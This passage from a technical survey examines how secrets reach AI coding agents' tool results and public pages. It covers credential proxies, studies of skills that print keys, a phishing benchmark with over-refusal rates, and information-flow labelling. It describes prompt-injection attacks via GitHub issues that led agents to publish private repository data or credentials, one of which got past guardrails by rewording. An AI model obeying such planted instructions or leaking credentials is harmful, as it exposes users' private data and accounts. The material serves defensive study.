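Anthropic documents the cloud sessions of Claude Code, a separate product, more fully. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers and never enter the session's virtual machine. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* adds that git inside the machine uses a different credential with limited scope, which a proxy verifies and exchanges for the user's GitHub token. This arrangement applies to environments that Anthropic hosts. Customers who run their own environments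 supply the git credentials themselves, or can opt in to the same proxy.

### Testing the Corvic vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vault keeps credentials away from code in the sandbox. They work for Corvic AI and tested its product, Corvic Security Vault, in their own account on the platform. The agent's code receives the name of a connector, such as "GitHub", and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's host.

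They ran two experiments on September 27, 2026. The first used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the second used one for GitHub. Together they comprised 16 scored probes, each with an expected result that the team had fixed in advance:

| What the probes tested | Probes |
|---|---|
| The vault adds credentials only for the configured host | 5 |
| The process environment contains no credential | 2 |
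| Files in the sandbox contain no credential | 2 |
| Other hosts receive no credential | 2 |
| The calling code cannot see the credential | 2 |
| The sandbox cannot obtain a cloud identity | 2 |
| An authorised call works | 1 |

All 16 probes gave the expected result. A call to GitHub succeeded although the code had supplied no credential. None of the 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of the 12 usual locations for credential files existed. Three echo services, which send back the requests they receive, returned no credential. A call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication.

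The call to FRED also failed, but because the vault was set up to send the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the URL. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a configuration fault that disclosed nothing. The fault also weakens the first experiment because, as they point out, tests for a missing credential mean little unless an authorised call works, and the FRED connector never made a successful call. The best evidence comes from the GitHub connector, where the vault demonstrably supplied a credential to one host and withheld it from others.

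Neither experiment tested the return path. The echo services were not configured destinations, so they had no credential to send back. Kenney and colleagues say they did not test a compromised configured destination, redirects, or the capture of refreshed tokens. They also searched for credentials partly by matching known formats, which can miss credentials in other formats.

### Three assumptions

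A credential proxy keeps the token out of tool results only if the sandbox has no other copy of it, no permitted service returns it, and the agent cannot alter the proxy.

A token in a vault often has a second copy elsewhere, such as in an old settings file, as Maiti's audit shows. Apache Magpie is an open-source framework whose agents handle unpublished security reports. Its *Secure agent setup* lists secrets in the project folder as a remaining risk. If a committed file or an issue comment contains a secret, the agent's file-reading tool brings it into the context, and none of Magpie's four layers of protection can prevent that. Magpie runs on Claude Code, whose sandbox confines shell commands but not the built-in file tools. Those tools have the same disk access as the user, so Magpie needs a separate set of rules to keep them away from credential files.

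Gaps in a proxy's coverage can also lead developers to make second copies of secrets. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the proxy adds no secrets to requests from the setup script, because the script runs before Claude Code connects to the proxy. A developer whose script needs a key may put the key in an ordinary environment variable, which every later command can read. OpenAI's placeholders work only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts, and Anthropic tells customers with their own sandboxes to run their own proxy.

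The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, acknowledge the second assumption. Their optional proxy sends each secret only to the hosts bound to it, but they warn that a permitted host can send the secret back to the agent. A developer who permits a host is therefore trusting it not to do so. Even if the host never returns the secret, the agent still learns whether the host accepted it.

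The third assumption requires more than putting the proxy in a separate process. Docker's proxy can run a helper program on the user's computer to fetch a secret. Docker advises users to keep that program, and any code or settings it loads, out of folders that the sandbox can write to, because otherwise the agent could change code that runs on the host with access to the secret. OpenClaw's maintainers caution that their proxy does not replace process and network isolation. They also caution that moving secrets out of configuration files does not stop an agent that runs commands directly on the host from reading other files.

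### Possession and use

The deploying agent never holds the token, but it can still replace the website with a blank page or publish a folder of customer records, because the proxy authenticates those uploads like any others.

Anyone who has a token can use it from any computer until it expires or its owner revokes it. Anthropic notes that an attacker with stolen session tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Someone who controls an agent behind a proxy can act only through that proxy, on the hosts it permits, and only until the session ends. This reduces the risk, but the permitted actions can still be harmful.

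Docker can connect a sandbox to the SSH agent on the user's computer, a program that holds private keys and signs login requests with them. Processes in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot read or copy a key. Jin and colleagues rejected this arrangement for CapSeal because misuse of a general signing service is hard to limit. Their broker runs the approved command itself, so workflows built on forwarded SSH agents have to change.

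Kenney and colleagues estimated how much a vault reduces various threats, scoring each threat out of 25 by multiplying likelihood by impact. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the scores for a connector with excessive permissions and for indirect prompt injection fell only from 20 to 15 and from 25 to 12. These scores are the team's judgments, not measurements. The pattern is still plausible because a vault does not change what the service allows the token to do.

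Developers can narrow those permissions when they create the token. Schmid recommends a GitHub token that works only for the repositories the agent needs. Some permissions are too coarse for this to help much. *Accessing GitHub* lists the same scope, `repo`, for copying a private repository and for creating a pull request, so a token with that scope allows both. Anthropic also found that narrow scopes are not an adequate substitute for a vault, since relying on them means assuming limits on what Claude could do with a restricted token, and those limits may not last as models improve.

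The proxy can also check individual actions. Anthropic's GitHub proxy for Claude Code blocks branch deletion and refuses API requests for repositories the user has not attached to the session. It does not restrict which branches a push can change, so Anthropic directs users to GitHub's branch protection for that.

NVIDIA's tutorial for its OpenShell sandbox shows the opposite case, where the model sees the secret but the proxy limits its use. The user pastes a GitHub token into the conversation, and Claude tries to push a file. The default policy permits only reading from GitHub, so the proxy blocks the push before it reaches the server. If the token leaked, however, someone outside the sandbox could use it without that restriction.

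Some actions fall outside a proxy's checks. Magpie's network filter allows GitHub and Google's services, which accept uploads as well as downloads. Magpie also runs GitHub's command-line program outside the sandbox, where the filter does not apply. For that program, Magpie's maintainers rely on a person to confirm each call that changes something.

Checks on individual actions work best when harmful requests look different from legitimate ones. A proxy can tell an upload from a deletion by the request's method and address. But an upload of customer records may have the same method, address and format as an upload of the new website, and in that case a rule that allows the website upload also allows the upload of customer records.

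## Documented leaks through tool results

A credential proxy protects only the secrets placed behind it. Many skills still read keys from environment variables and configuration files on the user's machine, and their scripts can print what they read. Two research groups have searched large collections of skills for this fault, and the rates they found differ by a factor of 46.

### Skills that print secrets

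Chen and colleagues studied a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 listed on the SkillsMP marketplace in February 2026. They define a credential leak as any exposure of a credential to a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated purpose.

Automatic searches of the skills' code and instructions left 3,156 candidates. Chen and colleagues ran each candidate in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task whose material contained planted instructions. A skill went on to the last stage if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run with planted instructions, and 1,427 did. Three reviewers then compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills that sent credentials only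 where they had declared and needed to, and judged 83 malicious and 437 careless.

The careless skills contained 1,371 separate issues:

| Where the skill exposed the credential | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Console logs, debug output and service replies | 1,007 | 352 |
| Source code, documentation and configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Command-line arguments, process parameters and web addresses | 110 | 77 |
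| Leftover files, such as shell history and caches | 5 | 5 |

The 1,007 issues in the first row are the most relevant to tool results, because the harness passes printed output to the model. For example, one Google Workspace skill printed an access token and a refresh token that can be used to get new access tokens.

Those 1,007 issues are 73.5% of all the issues found, but the 352 skills concerned make up 2.1% of the sample.

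Some of the 352 skills that exposed credentials in their output may have leaked only with an attacker's help. Of the 437 careless skills, 200 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 showed signs of a leak in at most one ordinary run, but in at least one run with planted instructions. Even if all 237 were among the 352, the remaining 115 would have to come from the 200. So between 115 and 200 skills, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the sample, exposed credentials in their output and leaked regularly without an attack.

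The results for the 237 skills also depend on Claude Code. The fake credentials were in the environment and in configuration files, so an agent that followed the planted instructions might have revealed them with little help from the skill's own code. Chen and colleagues also write that 466 of the 520 affected skills, counting both careless and malicious ones, leak during normal execution. That figure fits the other counts only if most of the 237 leaked once in their three ordinary runs, but the paper describes these skills as behaving normally without an attack.

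### A much lower count on ClawHub

Li and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills that another registry, ClawHub, held in March 2026. They used taint tracking, which follows a value through a program, to look for values that a skill reads from environment variables or credential files and then passes to a print or logging command.

The query flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of them, the lines around the print command contained further evidence of a credential, such as a reference to an SSH key or a variable named after an API key. One researcher read all 433 cases and confirmed that 22 skills print a real secret. The other 411 printed things like a host name, a file path, the name of a credential or a masked preview. A second researcher independently labelled 150 of the cases and agreed with the first on every one.

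| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | SkillsMP | ClawHub |
| Skills studied | 17,022, sampled at random | All 48,682 |
| What counts as a leak | Any exposure the skill neither declares nor needs | A real secret value in printed output |
| Method | Automatic screening, execution, then review | Automatic screening, then review of the code |
| Skills confirmed | 352 | 22 |
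| Share of skills studied | 2.1% | 0.05% |

The gap is partly due to the registries. More than half of ClawHub's skills contain only written instructions, with no code that could print anything. Among the 21,580 that do contain code, the 22 leaks amount to 0.1%. But counting only skills with code at most about doubles the rate, and SkillsMP has text-only skills too.

The studies' different criteria explain more. Li and colleagues count a skill only if its own code prints a genuine secret. Chen and colleagues' category also includes service replies, and some of its skills may have leaked only when their material contained planted instructions. Leaving out the skills that did not leak regularly in ordinary runs reduces their 352 skills to between 115 and 200.

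Some secrets do not exist until a program runs, such as a session token that a service issues during sign-in. A query that starts from environment variables and credential files can miss a skill that prints such a token, but a test run shows the token in the output.

Li and colleagues call their count of 22 a lower bound, mainly because of the 2,075 flagged skills with no sign of a credential near the print command. They read a random sample of 100 of these and found six real leaks, which suggests about 125 in the whole group (95% confidence interval roughly 58 to 259). In five of the six, the program read the secret in a different function or file, so searching more lines around the print command would not have helped. Wider searches added between 273 and 597 skills, but only one of the 34 they checked was a real leak. Their analysis also covers only Python and JavaScript, and it could not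 process some of the JavaScript projects.

Adding the estimated 125 gives 147 skills, or 0.3% of ClawHub. The comparable range for SkillsMP is 0.7% to 1.2%, so these rough corrections reduce the gap between the two studies from 46-fold to between two- and fourfold. Differences in how many skills contain code could explain much of the rest.

Li and colleagues had difficulty checking skills automatically, and a developer would too. Their query was wrong about 95% of the time even where it found evidence of a credential. They also tried a language model as the judge. Between 81% and 89% of the cases it reported were real, but it missed five or six of the 22 confirmed leaks.

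### Agents that already hold credentials

Neither registry study examines what happens after a secret reaches the output. *CredLeakBench* tests whether agents that already have account details in their context send those details to the wrong place. It therefore bears on the second promise, that the secret never reaches an unauthorised party.

The benchmark uses 15 fictional services, with simulated web pages and invented account data. It records a leak when the agent submits some of this data to an unauthorised page, whatever the agent writes about its intentions. In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to sign in. Half of the 512 links are legitimate and half lead to phishing pages. In the autonomous setting, the agent has the details of all the accounts and sorts an inbox without being asked to sign in anywhere. Half of the 256 inboxes contain a phishing message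 and the other half a legitimate one.

All seven models leaked data in both settings. The results for six of them, as averages over three runs, were:

| Model | Leaks, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, directed | False refusals, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 13.7% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 0.1% | 54.7% |
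| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 44.3% |

The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the highest leak rate in the directed setting, 76.7%.

Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting but also left more legitimate tasks undone. The term "false refusal" is slightly misleading, because the benchmark counts any legitimate case in which the agent submits no form, whether or not it refuses. An agent that sorted the inbox, reported a genuine bill and waited for instructions would count as refusing, although the user had asked for nothing more. Some of the rise in false refusals therefore reflects the scoring.

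The leak rates also depend on which pages the benchmark counts as unauthorised. These include pages at the correct address with an unencrypted connection. Sending a password over such a connection is a real fault, but a different one from giving it to an impostor. In the directed setting, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted data to 90.6% of these unencrypted pages but only 9.4% of pages with a misspelled address. The benchmark has eight kinds of phishing page in equal numbers, so the unencrypted pages account for more than a third of that model's leaks.

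Models can leak less without becoming less useful. When GPT-5-mini was given the official addresses and told to check each link against them, its leak rate in the directed setting fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed 23.4 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. But the check was only an instruction, so the model could still submit a password anywhere.

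A third setting tests whether an agent can avoid a phishing link and still complete the task. The phishing message concerns a genuine task, such as paying a bill, and the correct address is in the account records or an earlier email. GPT-5-mini did best, signing in at the correct address without leaking anything in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing here but never completed the sign-in.

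### Copies in settings files and repositories

A secret that has reached the model's context can also end up somewhere that neither the user nor the model put it. Claude Code's approval settings are the best-documented case. Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a new kind of command. The security company Lakera found that if the user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact text of the command in a settings file in the project folder. Any password in the command is saved with it, and developers sometimes publish the whole folder, including that file.

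*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a typical sequence. A user asks Claude to look something up in a test database. Claude proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration, and the user approves the command permanently. Because the model wrote the command, the password was in its context before reaching the settings file. The same is probably true of many secrets in these files, although some may have come from the user's own messages rather than a tool result.

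On November 5, 2026, the security company Apiiro published the results of a search for such files on GitHub. News reports gave conflicting totals, largely because they confused files with secrets. The figures fit together as follows:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 104,185 | Public copies of the settings file |
| 1,122 | Copies that contain at least one secret |
| 1,379 | Different secrets in those 1,122 copies |
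| 1,160 | Further secrets in older versions of files, shared settings files and published agent transcripts |
| 2,539 | All secrets found (1,379 + 1,160) |
| 1,994 | Repositories that contain them |

Most of these numbers appear in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) gives the same total. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) correctly describes 1,122 as the number of copies of the settings file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) instead reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which would total 2,282 rather than 2,539. Ganglani's *Claude Code 'Don't Ask Again' Leaked 1,122 Secrets* (2026) makes the same mistake in its title and elsewhere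 uses 1,122 as the number of repositories.

*Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords and 122 service keys for Supabase, a hosted database platform. Any of these 501 credentials that still worked could open a database with no further steps. Apiiro did not try any of them, so nobody knows how many still worked.

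Only about 1.1% of the published files contained a secret, but the risk grows with use. Cornelißen reports a secret in one of every ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behavior with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Of the 16 coding agents it compared, only Claude Code saved complete commands this way by default. Cornelißen concludes that the fault lies in how Claude Code stores approvals, not in the model, so Anthropic could fix it in the harness. The head of Claude Code replied on Hacker News that the company was considering a way to remove secrets from saved approvals, IT Post reported on November 8.

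Lakera had described the problem months earlier. It scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and found the settings file in 428 of them. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 33 of the files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. That is one file in 13, compared with about one in 93 in Apiiro's search. The searches covered different kinds of publication, so the lower rate in Apiiro's later search does not show that the problem has become rarer. TechTalks published its report in April, and Claude Code was still saving commands this way in November.

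Deleting a published secret often leaves other copies in place. After Chen and colleagues reported the skills with credentials in their files, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases. But credentials removed from the original repositories were still present in more than 50 forks, which are copies made by other users. Developers who find such a leak therefore have to replace the credential as well as delete it.

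Agents also publish private material without any attacker, while following an ordinary request. Developers often ask a coding agent to summarise its changes and attach screenshots for a reviewer. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images that had become public on GitHub this way. They came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI laboratory and one of the world's largest technology companies. Some showed secrets, personal data or access to live administrator accounts. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images also included billing records. Searching the text of tool results for known passwords would not have caught these leaks, because the information was in images.

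In another case, described by the code-analysis company Sonar, a security researcher recorded the traffic of xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, and found it uploading entire repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had placed a test API key and a test database password in a configuration file, and both appeared unaltered in the upload. A secret could therefore leave the computer even if no tool result ever contained it.

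### Three attacks through GitHub

Agents that work with GitHub are exposed to prompt injection because they read text from strangers and can also access private code. Researchers have disclosed several attacks that exploit this combination.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak in agents that used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol. It planted instructions in an issue, a public message in which anyone can report a problem with a project. The agent read the issue, retrieved information from the user's private repositories, including personal details such as a salary, and published it in a public pull request, a proposed change to the project. Invariant Labs had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so no real user lost data. It argued that the server's code contained no bug and that GitHub could not solve the problem in the server alone.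 GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode, in which the server withholds public content from authors who cannot change the repository. A harness that labelled the private data as confidential could have blocked the public pull request, regardless of who wrote the issue.

In the second case, from April 2026, Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins University showed that prompt injection could make three agents connected to GitHub reveal credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot. ThreatCluster, which carries The Register's report, says that all three companies paid the researchers a bounty. None published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier used to look up a security flaw. Guan said that some customers were still running a vulnerable version and might never find out. Without advisories, outsiders are also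 unlikely to learn whether anyone used the flaws before the companies knew about them.

Researchers carried out the third attack, GitLost, which Noma Labs disclosed on July 6, 2026. The attack targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets agents work on a project automatically (*GitLost*, 2026). The instructions were again in a public issue. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, reports that the agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from a private repository of the same organisation and posted its contents as a public comment.

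GitLost followed almost the same path as the May 2025 attack, from a public issue to a private repository and back to a public page. This time GitHub had guardrails against such manipulation, but the researchers got past them by trying different wordings, which would not affect a rule against posting private data publicly.

Li and colleagues provide a rare estimate of how often planted instructions succeed. They ran 200 ClawHub skills that their screening had flagged for unsafe code, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the agent. In 97 cases (48.5%), the agent ran a harmless test command that the researchers had hidden in outside content. In 95 of those cases, the agent ran the command through its own shell before the skill started, and that shell can read any secret in the sandbox. The figure comes from one weak model in a test setup, and newer models may behave differently. In a smaller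 trial, the larger GPT-4o refused values that were obviously code, but not ones that looked like ordinary data.

### The rate in everyday use

These studies and incidents show that secrets reach model contexts and public pages by several routes, but none measures how often this happens in ordinary work. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many agent sessions involve a secret and in how many of those the secret appears in a tool result. The data is in session logs on users' computers and AI companies' servers.

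The registry studies count programs rather than the sessions in which they run. A skill that prints a token does no harm if nobody runs it, while a single popular skill could expose thousands of users. Li and colleagues found that the 381 skills with at least one confirmed flaw had a combined 529,181 downloads, and that 83% of those skills were still available six months after the first snapshot. But only 22 of the 381 print a secret, and automated copying inflates download counts.

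Searches of public files cannot find a secret that stayed on a private computer or in a provider's logs. The largest count available has the same limitation. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises research by GitGuardian, which found nearly 29 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits made with AI assistance contained secrets about twice as often as commits made without it. This rate describes what developers publish, not what models read. It also doesn't show that the assistants caused the difference, since people who use them may work on different projects or have less experience.

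A similar problem affects Chen and colleagues' finding that 72% of the cases with credentials written into a skill's files showed signs of AI-assisted development. If about 72% of all skills were written with AI help, the figure would not show whether AI tools make these mistakes more likely.

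## Tracking labels through the model's context

In the GitLost attack, an agent read a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. A harness that stores the conversation as plain text has no record that part of it was private. Taint tracking keeps that record by attaching a label to each piece of data that enters a program and passing the label on to everything computed from that data.

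### The labelled loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary agent loop. Each label states who may read the data and whether its source is trusted. The user's message and the harness's instructions normally start out public and trusted. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. A tool returns a result with a label.
2. The harness adds the result to the conversation. The conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the result's label.
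3. The harness queries the model, and whatever the model writes inherits the label of the whole conversation.
4. If the model requests a tool call, the call and its arguments carry that label too. The harness checks them against a policy and runs the tool only if they pass.

The label in step 1 has to cover everything that could have affected the result. For a tool $f$, let $R(f)$ be the stored data it may read, $\tau(x)$ the label of an item $x$ in that data, $\ell_f$ the label of the call and $\ell_a$ the label of an argument $a$. The result's label is then

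$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x) \;\sqcup\; \ell_f \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{a} \ell_a.$$

Anything the tool may write gets the same label, so a secret keeps its label if one tool saves it to a file and another reads it back.

Under the confidentiality policy, the harness allows a call only if everyone who can read the destination channel is also allowed to read the argument being sent. A prompt injection can still steer the model, but the injected call can't send data to anyone the data's label excludes. A separate integrity policy can block important actions once untrusted data has entered the conversation.

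Suppose the deploy script fails and prints the token, which only the developer and the hosting company may read. The agent then looks for an explanation in an internal note that only the developer and a colleague may read.

| Event | Who may read the new text | Who may read the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the new site | Everyone | Everyone |
| The script prints the token | Developer, hosting company | Developer, hosting company |
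| The agent reads the internal note | Developer, colleague | Developer |

With sets of readers, the join is the intersection, so the last step is

$$\{\text{developer, host}\} \cap \{\text{developer, colleague}\} = \{\text{developer}\}.$$

Once the agent has read the note, the harness blocks support requests to the hosting company, which it previously allowed, because the model might quote the note. It blocks public comments as soon as the token appears.

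The harness labels the token only after the script has printed it, then passes it to the model with the rest of the conversation. The loop by itself can therefore keep the token from unauthorised recipients of tool calls, but not from the model's context or the model provider. The protection against unauthorised recipients is only explicit secrecy, so observers may still learn something from which tools the agent calls.

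Costa and colleagues check only tool calls because they treat model queries as harmless. They note that the harness could instead check every action, including queries. It could then refuse to send the conversation to a provider that the conversation's label excludes. But the agent would have to stop as soon as a script printed the token, unless the harness could remove the token from the conversation.

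### Label creep

A conversation's label can only become more restrictive as the conversation grows, which is called label creep. Having the model summarise the conversation doesn't help, because the summary inherits the conversation's label. Starting a new conversation resets the label, but the agent loses what it has learned.

In the deployment example, label creep prevents the agent from even retrying the upload. The website is public, but after the failure everything the model writes is labeled as readable only by the developer and the hosting company. The harness has to treat the retry command as if it might contain the token, even if the command is identical to the original and contains nothing secret.

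A shell command can read any environment variable in its session, so $R(f)$ for the shell tool includes the token. Costa and colleagues' rule therefore labels the output of every command secret, even a list of file names. Avoiding this requires knowing what each command actually read.

In an ordinary program, a statement such as $b := a + c$ shows which values affect $b$. A language model has no comparable statement. It converts each short piece of text in its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses all the embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next piece. It chooses one, adds it to the input and repeats the process. Any earlier piece can shift the probabilities, and nothing in the program shows which ones did.

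Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) write in *GIF* that any part of a language model's input may influence any part of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through language models an open problem. For now, a harness can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

That assumption can keep an agent from finishing its tasks. When Costa and colleagues turned on policy checks for an agent that used this simple loop, the share of Slack tasks it completed in the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 93.3% to 20%. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, not secrecy, but confidentiality labels build up by the same rule. A harness can ask the user instead of blocking the call, but then label creep leads to many approval requests. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RTBAS* that users who get too many of these begin to approve them without thinking.

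### Removing text the model does not need

If the model can write the retry command without the token or the internal note, the harness can remove both from the context and have the model write the command again. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a search.

The model first answers a prompt $x$ using the full context $C$, which gives an answer $y$. The harness then considers a more permissive label $L'$ and keeps only the documents that this label allows, written $C_{|L'}$. It accepts the smaller context if

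$$U(p(y \mid x, C)) - U(p(y \mid x, C_{|L'})) \le \lambda.$$

Here $p(y \mid x, C)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, and $U$ measures how well the model predicts the answer, using negative perplexity. The threshold $\lambda$ sets how much worse the prediction may become. If the smaller context passes, the search tries even more permissive labels.

The harness then runs the model again on the smaller context, which contains only text that $L'$ allows, and returns the new answer with the label $L'$. It can't relabel the old answer, because the model wrote that answer after reading the restricted documents.

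Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on invented personal details, news articles and agent conversations. The method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on every dataset. The search is certain to find all the most permissive labels only if adding documents never makes the model worse at predicting the answer, which is not always true. When the search misses a more permissive label, the output gets a label that is stricter than necessary, but this doesn't leak information.

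Zhong and colleagues object that the search is slow. They estimate that it needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels. They also point out that Siddiqui and colleagues label a response but do not specify how to check later tool calls against a policy.

Their own system, RTBAS, replaces the search with a screener that selects the parts of the conversation relevant to the next step. The harness joins the labels of those parts and redacts everything with a more restrictive label than the result. The model then proposes tool calls from what remains. If a call would violate the policy, the harness asks the user. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on different parts of its input.

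Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks involving private data. With the language model as the screener, RTBAS requested unnecessary confirmation in three tasks and failed to request necessary confirmation in four. With the attention-based screener, it requested unnecessary confirmation in six and also missed four. A system that requested confirmation for every call did so unnecessarily in 11. Because RTBAS hides data that the screener marks as irrelevant, a miss can mean that the agent goes ahead without a card number it needed, rather than that private data leaked.

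RTBAS roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks. When there was no attack, its language-model version completed 10% fewer tasks across the benchmark.

If the labels are correct, both methods deterministically guarantee that the final answer contains no text copied from anything the harness removed, even if the search or screener chooses poorly. But neither method keeps the token away from every model. Siddiqui and colleagues first run the model on the full context. In RTBAS, either the screening model reads the whole conversation or the main model writes a preliminary answer from it.

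The choice of what to remove can also reveal information. Suppose the screener keeps an error message when the token has expired and drops it when the token is valid. The label of the next call then depends on whether the token is valid, and the harness's decision to allow that call may depend on it too. Screener mistakes can compromise security through this implicit flow, although Zhong and colleagues write that they cannot. Their claim is true of text copied into the final answer.

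### Estimating what influenced an action

Other researchers leave the conversation intact and try to measure which parts of it affected an action. This could reduce false alarms, but a measurement error can then hide a real leak.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after a run. It adds a unique marker to data from each untrusted source, then searches later tool calls for the marker, overlapping text and passages with a similar meaning. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves labels with the data an agent stores, so it can trace information from one session to another.

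Comparing meanings is a poor way to find secrets. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which proposes a different label-based defence, points out that such comparisons fail on short or restructured outputs. A password is short and has no meaning to compare, so NeuroTaint would have to find it through the marker, text matching or a language model's judgment.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while a baseline modelled on FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms.

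The comparison provides little evidence about Costa and colleagues' labelled loop. Within a session, that loop labels everything the model writes after reading a labelled result, so it may report too many flows but cannot miss one. The baseline worked differently, and 40 of its 92 misses came from four frameworks in which it never raised an alarm. Cai and colleagues' criticism of how labels work across sessions is stronger. If an agent saves a note containing the token on Monday and reads it in a new session on Thursday, the label is gone unless the harness stored it with the note.

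NeuroTaint cannot prevent a leak because it runs afterwards. It can still tell the owner of a token that the token needs replacing.

Štorek and colleagues measure influence inside the model. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, adds small random changes $N$ to the embeddings of one passage and calculates how much the next piece of output, $Y$, reveals about those changes. The measure is the mutual information $I(N;Y)$, which is zero if the output doesn't depend on the changes at all. An exact calculation is too expensive, so they prove an upper bound:

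$$I(N;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(\mathrm{Id} + \tau M) + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the size of the random changes, $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, and the matrix $M$ measures how strongly changes to the passage affect the output probabilities. The error term $o(\tau)$ shrinks faster than $\tau$. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains planted instructions to recommend the applicant at a high salary. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the agent's recommendation to those instructions and 27 bits to the employer's real criteria.

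Lean has checked the proof, but the theorem does not guarantee secrecy. Noninterference compares runs with different tokens, which may have no characters in common. The theorem covers only very small changes around one prompt, and a model's output may barely change in response to those but change a lot with a different token. In practice, the system also estimates the influence from random samples, and another language model reads the most influential passages and decides whether to allow the action.

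Štorek and colleagues tested the ranking separately from that decision by measuring the probability that a run with a violation ranks above one without. A random ranking scores 0.5. Averaged over six models, Geometric Information Flow scored between 0.75 and 0.91 on AgentDojo's prompt injections, depending on how many top-ranked pieces of text the test examined. It did worse on leaks of private data, the problem that matters most for secrets, scoring only 0.64 to 0.75 even though the private parts of the input were already identified for the test.

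Štorek and colleagues rebuilt RTBAS's attention method, and their version scored 0.54 to 0.57 on the same leaks, barely better than chance. RTBAS tolerates a poor screener better than a monitor does, because with redaction many of the screener's mistakes result in failed tasks or extra confirmations.

| System | What happens to restricted text | Cost of a wrong estimate | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
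| Siddiqui and colleagues | The harness removes it before the final answer | A needlessly restrictive label | Exact label in at least 75% of cases |
| RTBAS | The harness redacts it before the final answer | A lost task or needless confirmation | 4 misses and 3 or 6 false alarms in 37 tasks |
| NeuroTaint | It stays, and an audit follows the run | An undetected leak or a false alarm | 13 misses and 16 false alarms in 400 scenarios |
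| Geometric Information Flow | It stays, and a model judges the action | A leak or a needlessly blocked action | Ranking score of 0.64 to 0.75 for private data |

### Labels in released software

By mid-2026, Microsoft and GitHub had added labels to several products, mostly as experiments. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a way to send labels through the Model Context Protocol, using the `_meta` field that tool calls and results have for extra information. An agent that doesn't support labels can ignore the field.

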